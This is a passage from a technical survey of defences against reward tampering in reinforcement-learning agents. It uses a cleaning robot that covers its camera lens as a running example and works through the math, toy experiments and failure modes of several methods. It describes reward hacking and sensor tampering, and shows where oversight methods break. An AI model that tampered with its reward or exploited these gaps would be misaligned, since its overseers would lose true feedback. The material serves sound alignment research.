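Under this condition, the expected later probability of any function u is

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s) = C(u)

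The two reward predictions cancel, and exactly one reward equals u(s), so only C(u) remains. Putting this into the value equation gives

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · Σᵤ C(u) · u(s)

The received reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximises, so the agent cannot gain by making the signal look better. It can still learn from the reward once it arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change one's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

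For example, suppose the robot's owner scores each step while the lens is clear, and the software returns 1 when the lens is covered. The robot considers two utility functions. Under "clean", a step of cleaning is worth 0.8 and standing idle on a dirty floor is worth 0. Under "quiet", cleaning is still worth 0.8 but standing idle is worth 1. The robot gives "clean" a probability of 90 per cent and "quiet" 10 per cent.

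| Action | Chance of receiving 1, by B | Chance of receiving 1, by C | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stand idle, lens clear | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stand idle, lens covered | 100% | 10% | 1 | Not allowed |

The unconstrained robot covers its lens because the resulting reward of 1 would rule out "clean" and make "quiet" certain, and standing idle is worth 1 under "quiet". The robot has replaced a probable goal with an improbable one that is easier to satisfy. The constraint excludes covering the lens because B and C differ on the reward for that action, so the constrained robot cleans.

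Being able to query the robot's beliefs is enough, so the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or work out from the robot's internal states whether its sensors are accurate. The design also avoids the realistic agent's incentive to stop its own learning, because the constrained agent evaluates each future by the beliefs it would have in that future.

### How far the theorem reaches

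Everitt and Hutter checked the theorem in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor, which could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3, or always report 3. The agents could go to any state, and the reward agent always chose one that reported 3. The constrained agent chose only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. The test confirms the calculation, but the agents did not have to learn what their actions did.

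The theorem covers one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to later work. The agent can still tamper by accident. While the robot cleans, both of its utility functions predict 0.8, so a fault that replaced every score with 0.8 would pass the consistency check. Everitt and Hutter give two similar distortions in a chess example and claim that these pass whatever the agent does. By their own definition, the distortions pass only in the neutral position, where both candidate functions give 0. They also expect the agent to prefer accurate sensors, since altering a signal cannot add information, but an agent that acts only once has no use for better information.

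Finding a suitable C is also an open problem, because C has to predict the same rewards as B wherever the sensors are accurate. One approach starts from B and uses a few states that the designer knows to be free of tampering. Each of these states gives a set of equations,

B(r | s) = Σᵤ C(u) · [u(s) = r]

one for each possible reward, and the designer solves them for the unknown probabilities C(u). In the toy model, with seven rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The other approach starts from C and specifies how the sensors distort the reward in every state. A designer who could do that would hardly need the method, since the agent could then maximise the undistorted reward directly.

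Learned beliefs will rarely match exactly, so a practical version would need some tolerance. The paper does not establish how much is safe. If the robot could raise the chance of receiving 1 while idle from 10 to 15 per cent without failing the check, tampering could raise its value from 0.1 to 0.15.

The set of candidate functions can also cause trouble if it includes one that values the received reward itself, like Cohen's proximal hypothesis, because no reward can be evidence against that function. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little prior weight to matter.

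An agent that infers its goal from a person's actions or advice, instead of from a reward, still needs a constraint, because it could alter its sensors so that the evidence favours an easier goal. Everitt and Hutter expect their constraint to extend to these agents but do not prove it.

### Feedback about one state from another

The constraint stops the agent from seeking corrupt evidence but doesn't help it recognise evidence that is already corrupt. In the corrupt-reward model, even an agent that used reward only as evidence could settle permanently in a bad state, because it could observe each state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the agent can also learn about a state from other states. For example, the robot could stand in the hall, with its lens clear, and ask its owner how she would score a covered lens.

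They call this decoupled feedback. In each state s, the agent observes the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if s provides no information about s′. Some states are safe, which means that everything the agent observes there is correct. At most q of the others are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from

- at least one safe state, or
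- more than 2q states.

If a safe state reports the reward of another state, the agent can trust that report. Otherwise the agent takes the majority of at least 2q + 1 reports, which must be right because at most q of them are wrong. If only the covered-lens state is corrupt (q = 1), observing it from three states is enough. The covered camera reports 1, but the other two reports are correctly 0, so the majority is 0.

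The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Let D be the largest expected number of steps between two states by the quickest route. The agent then learns all the true rewards within an expected time of at most

4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With 25 states, two actions and D = 5, this is 320 million steps. The bound is loose because the proof has the agent wander at random. Once the true rewards are learnable, an agent that maximises expected true reward has an average regret per step that falls to zero.

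Whether real feedback meets these conditions depends on its source. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values could, because an agent can hear a story in many places and a story can describe any situation. Careful human evaluations could also work if the agent receives them in a laboratory known to be safe. They are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a person's actions, because an action mainly gives information about states within easy reach. If the agent misreads the person in one state, as in their earlier example, it may be unable to tell the error from the person's real wish to be there. If it considers corruption the less likely explanation, it may stay in the wrong state forever.

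The vote also fails if errors are not confined to a few places. Stories may share a bias, and a person may be wrong about the same thing wherever the robot asks. Tampering can also spread errors, because a robot that rewrites the program that processes its feedback then gets corrupted feedback in every room. The model excludes this case by assuming that the corruption function is fixed.

### Choosing at random among good options

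Some designers will have only the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should then optimise less strictly, using Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. Their simplest agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

Let N be the number of states to choose from. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case these are truly worth 0. The rest are worth at least δ, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least δ(1 − q/N). To turn this into a guarantee, the theorem uses the same generous assumptions under which the standard agents did badly: the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. The best threshold is then δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the regret per step is at most

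1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Share of states that may be corrupt | Best threshold δ | Largest regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Under the same assumptions, the worst-case regret of the standard agents could approach 1. Randomising helps because the corrupt states in these examples are exactly the ones a maximiser prefers. If corrupt states were scattered at random, randomising would not help.

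The agent must randomise over outcomes, not actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks randomly between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the honest one.

A similar problem arises when the agent can't stay in one place, since many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues give a more general agent that samples policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. They consider it impractical because it has to evaluate every stationary policy. Its guarantee is also weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

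They tested the simple agent on the 25-tile grid where ordinary Q-learning earned a true reward of 0.009. With four goal tiles, the simple agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, it earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile exceed any of these thresholds, so an ideal quantiliser would have averaged 0.45 at all three. The paper does not explain the shortfall.

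Quantilisation limits the damage but does not prevent it, because it does not help the agent identify the corrupt states. Suppose the robot has 999 cleaning routines that score 0.8 and one routine that covers the lens. At a threshold of 0.8, its expected intended reward is 0.8 × 0.999, or about 0.799, but one robot in a thousand will choose to cover the lens and keep it covered. If there were as many ways to cover the lens as to clean, half of the robots would cover it. At a threshold of 0.9, every robot would cover its lens, because no cleaning routine scores that highly. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that high true rewards are common at every level.

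The bound also sets the worst outcome at 0, so a robot that locks its owner out scores no worse than one that leaves the floor dirty. Cohen's objection about imperfect predictors, described earlier, raises further doubt for very capable agents.

### Repairing a reward that is mostly right

More recent methods start from a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is an existing way of doing the task that need not be very good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from October 2025, assumes that a proxy may need correcting in only a few situations. It adds a learned correction g to the proxy and improves it in rounds:

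1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Show a person what this policy does alongside what the reference policy does, and ask which is better.
3. Adjust g to fit all the answers so far, and repeat.

The method assumes that the person prefers one recording to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first recording's total reward minus the second's. The camera gives 80 for cleaning and 100 for a covered lens, so x is −20 for cleaning, and under this assumption the probability that the owner prefers cleaning is about two in a billion. If she does prefer it, the reward needs a large correction.

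Her answer doesn't determine whether g should raise the reward for cleaning or lower the reward for a covered lens. The method is biased towards lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour, assuming that most reward hacking comes from proxies that score something too highly. It also discourages changes where the proxy already matches the person's judgement. Both biases weaken over time, in case the assumption is wrong.

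The paper tested the method on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and on the tomato-watering gridworld. The method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training and always outperformed the reference policy. But in the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance.

One theoretical result shows that the method's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. It applies to a version with more exploration than the experiments used, and it requires the true total reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Another result covers the tested version. Once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the person compares every pair of possible recordings without error and the repaired reward fits all the answers.

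In the experiments, a simulated judge gave the answers using the true reward, so it knew whether the tomatoes were really wet. A person who saw them through the same bucket as the agent would not know. If the robot's owner compares only camera recordings, the owner could prefer a photograph of a clean floor, and the method would then reinforce the tampering.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

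In an April 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues train the agent without further feedback. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation c with the proxy in the situations the reference policy encounters, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

To compare rewards fairly, they rescale each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set then equals c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times some z that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst z is most negative where the new policy spends more time than the reference policy did. If p̄ is the new policy's average proxy reward, its guaranteed reward is

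c · p̄ − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − p̄²)

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's share of time in each situation by the reference policy's share, averaging the squares of these ratios over the reference policy's visits, and subtracting 1.

Suppose the reference robot's lens is accidentally covered in 1 per cent of steps. In half of the other steps the floor is spotless and the camera correctly scores it 1. In the rest, the camera correctly scores the floor 0.6. The camera's scores then have a correlation of 0.89 with the intended reward. The table gives rewards in standard deviations from the reference robot's average.

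| Policy | Camera's score | Guaranteed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the floor spotless | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Keep the lens covered | 0.99 | −3.70 | −3.70 |

The camera gives the last two policies the same score, but the guarantee penalises them differently. A robot that always covers its lens does so 100 times as often as the reference robot did, so its penalty is large. If the reference robot had never covered its lens, the penalty would be infinite.

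The guarantee depends on c, which designers usually don't know. If they assumed c was 1, the penalty would disappear and the robot would be indifferent between spotless cleaning and a covered lens. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best value. They tried several values in each of five environments and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

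Their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, which also penalises departures from a reference policy. Their agents were also competitive on the true reward. A variant limits the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features, which makes the worst case easier to interpret. However, the variant lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

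The method is least reliable in situations the reference policy never encounters, where new kinds of tampering are likely to be. The penalty there should be enormous, but a neural network has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still entered such situations when this network had too little training. More training reduced the problem, but the network may still miss rare events. They left those runs out of their evaluation and reported separately how much time the agents spent in such situations.

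### What each method asks of the designer

Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources of evidence because this makes it easier to check one against another. The methods also differ in what they require of the designer.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey's value learner | Candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence | A rule that accepts evidence the agent can forge |
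| Value reinforcement learning with the constraint | A prior over utility functions that predicts the same rewards as the agent's world model when the sensors are accurate | Beliefs that match only roughly, or a candidate function that values the signal itself; unproven beyond one action |
| Decoupled feedback | Reports on every state from a safe state or from more than 2q others | Errors that the reports share, or corruption that follows the agent |
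| Quantilisation | A threshold that many honest options can reach | Many ways to tamper, or a threshold above what honest work can earn |
| Repair from comparisons | A proxy, a reference policy and a judge who can see what really happened | A judge who sees only forged observations |
| Worst case over correlated rewards | A proxy, a reference policy and their correlation with the true reward | A correlation set too high, or unfamiliar situations that the agent fails to recognise as such |
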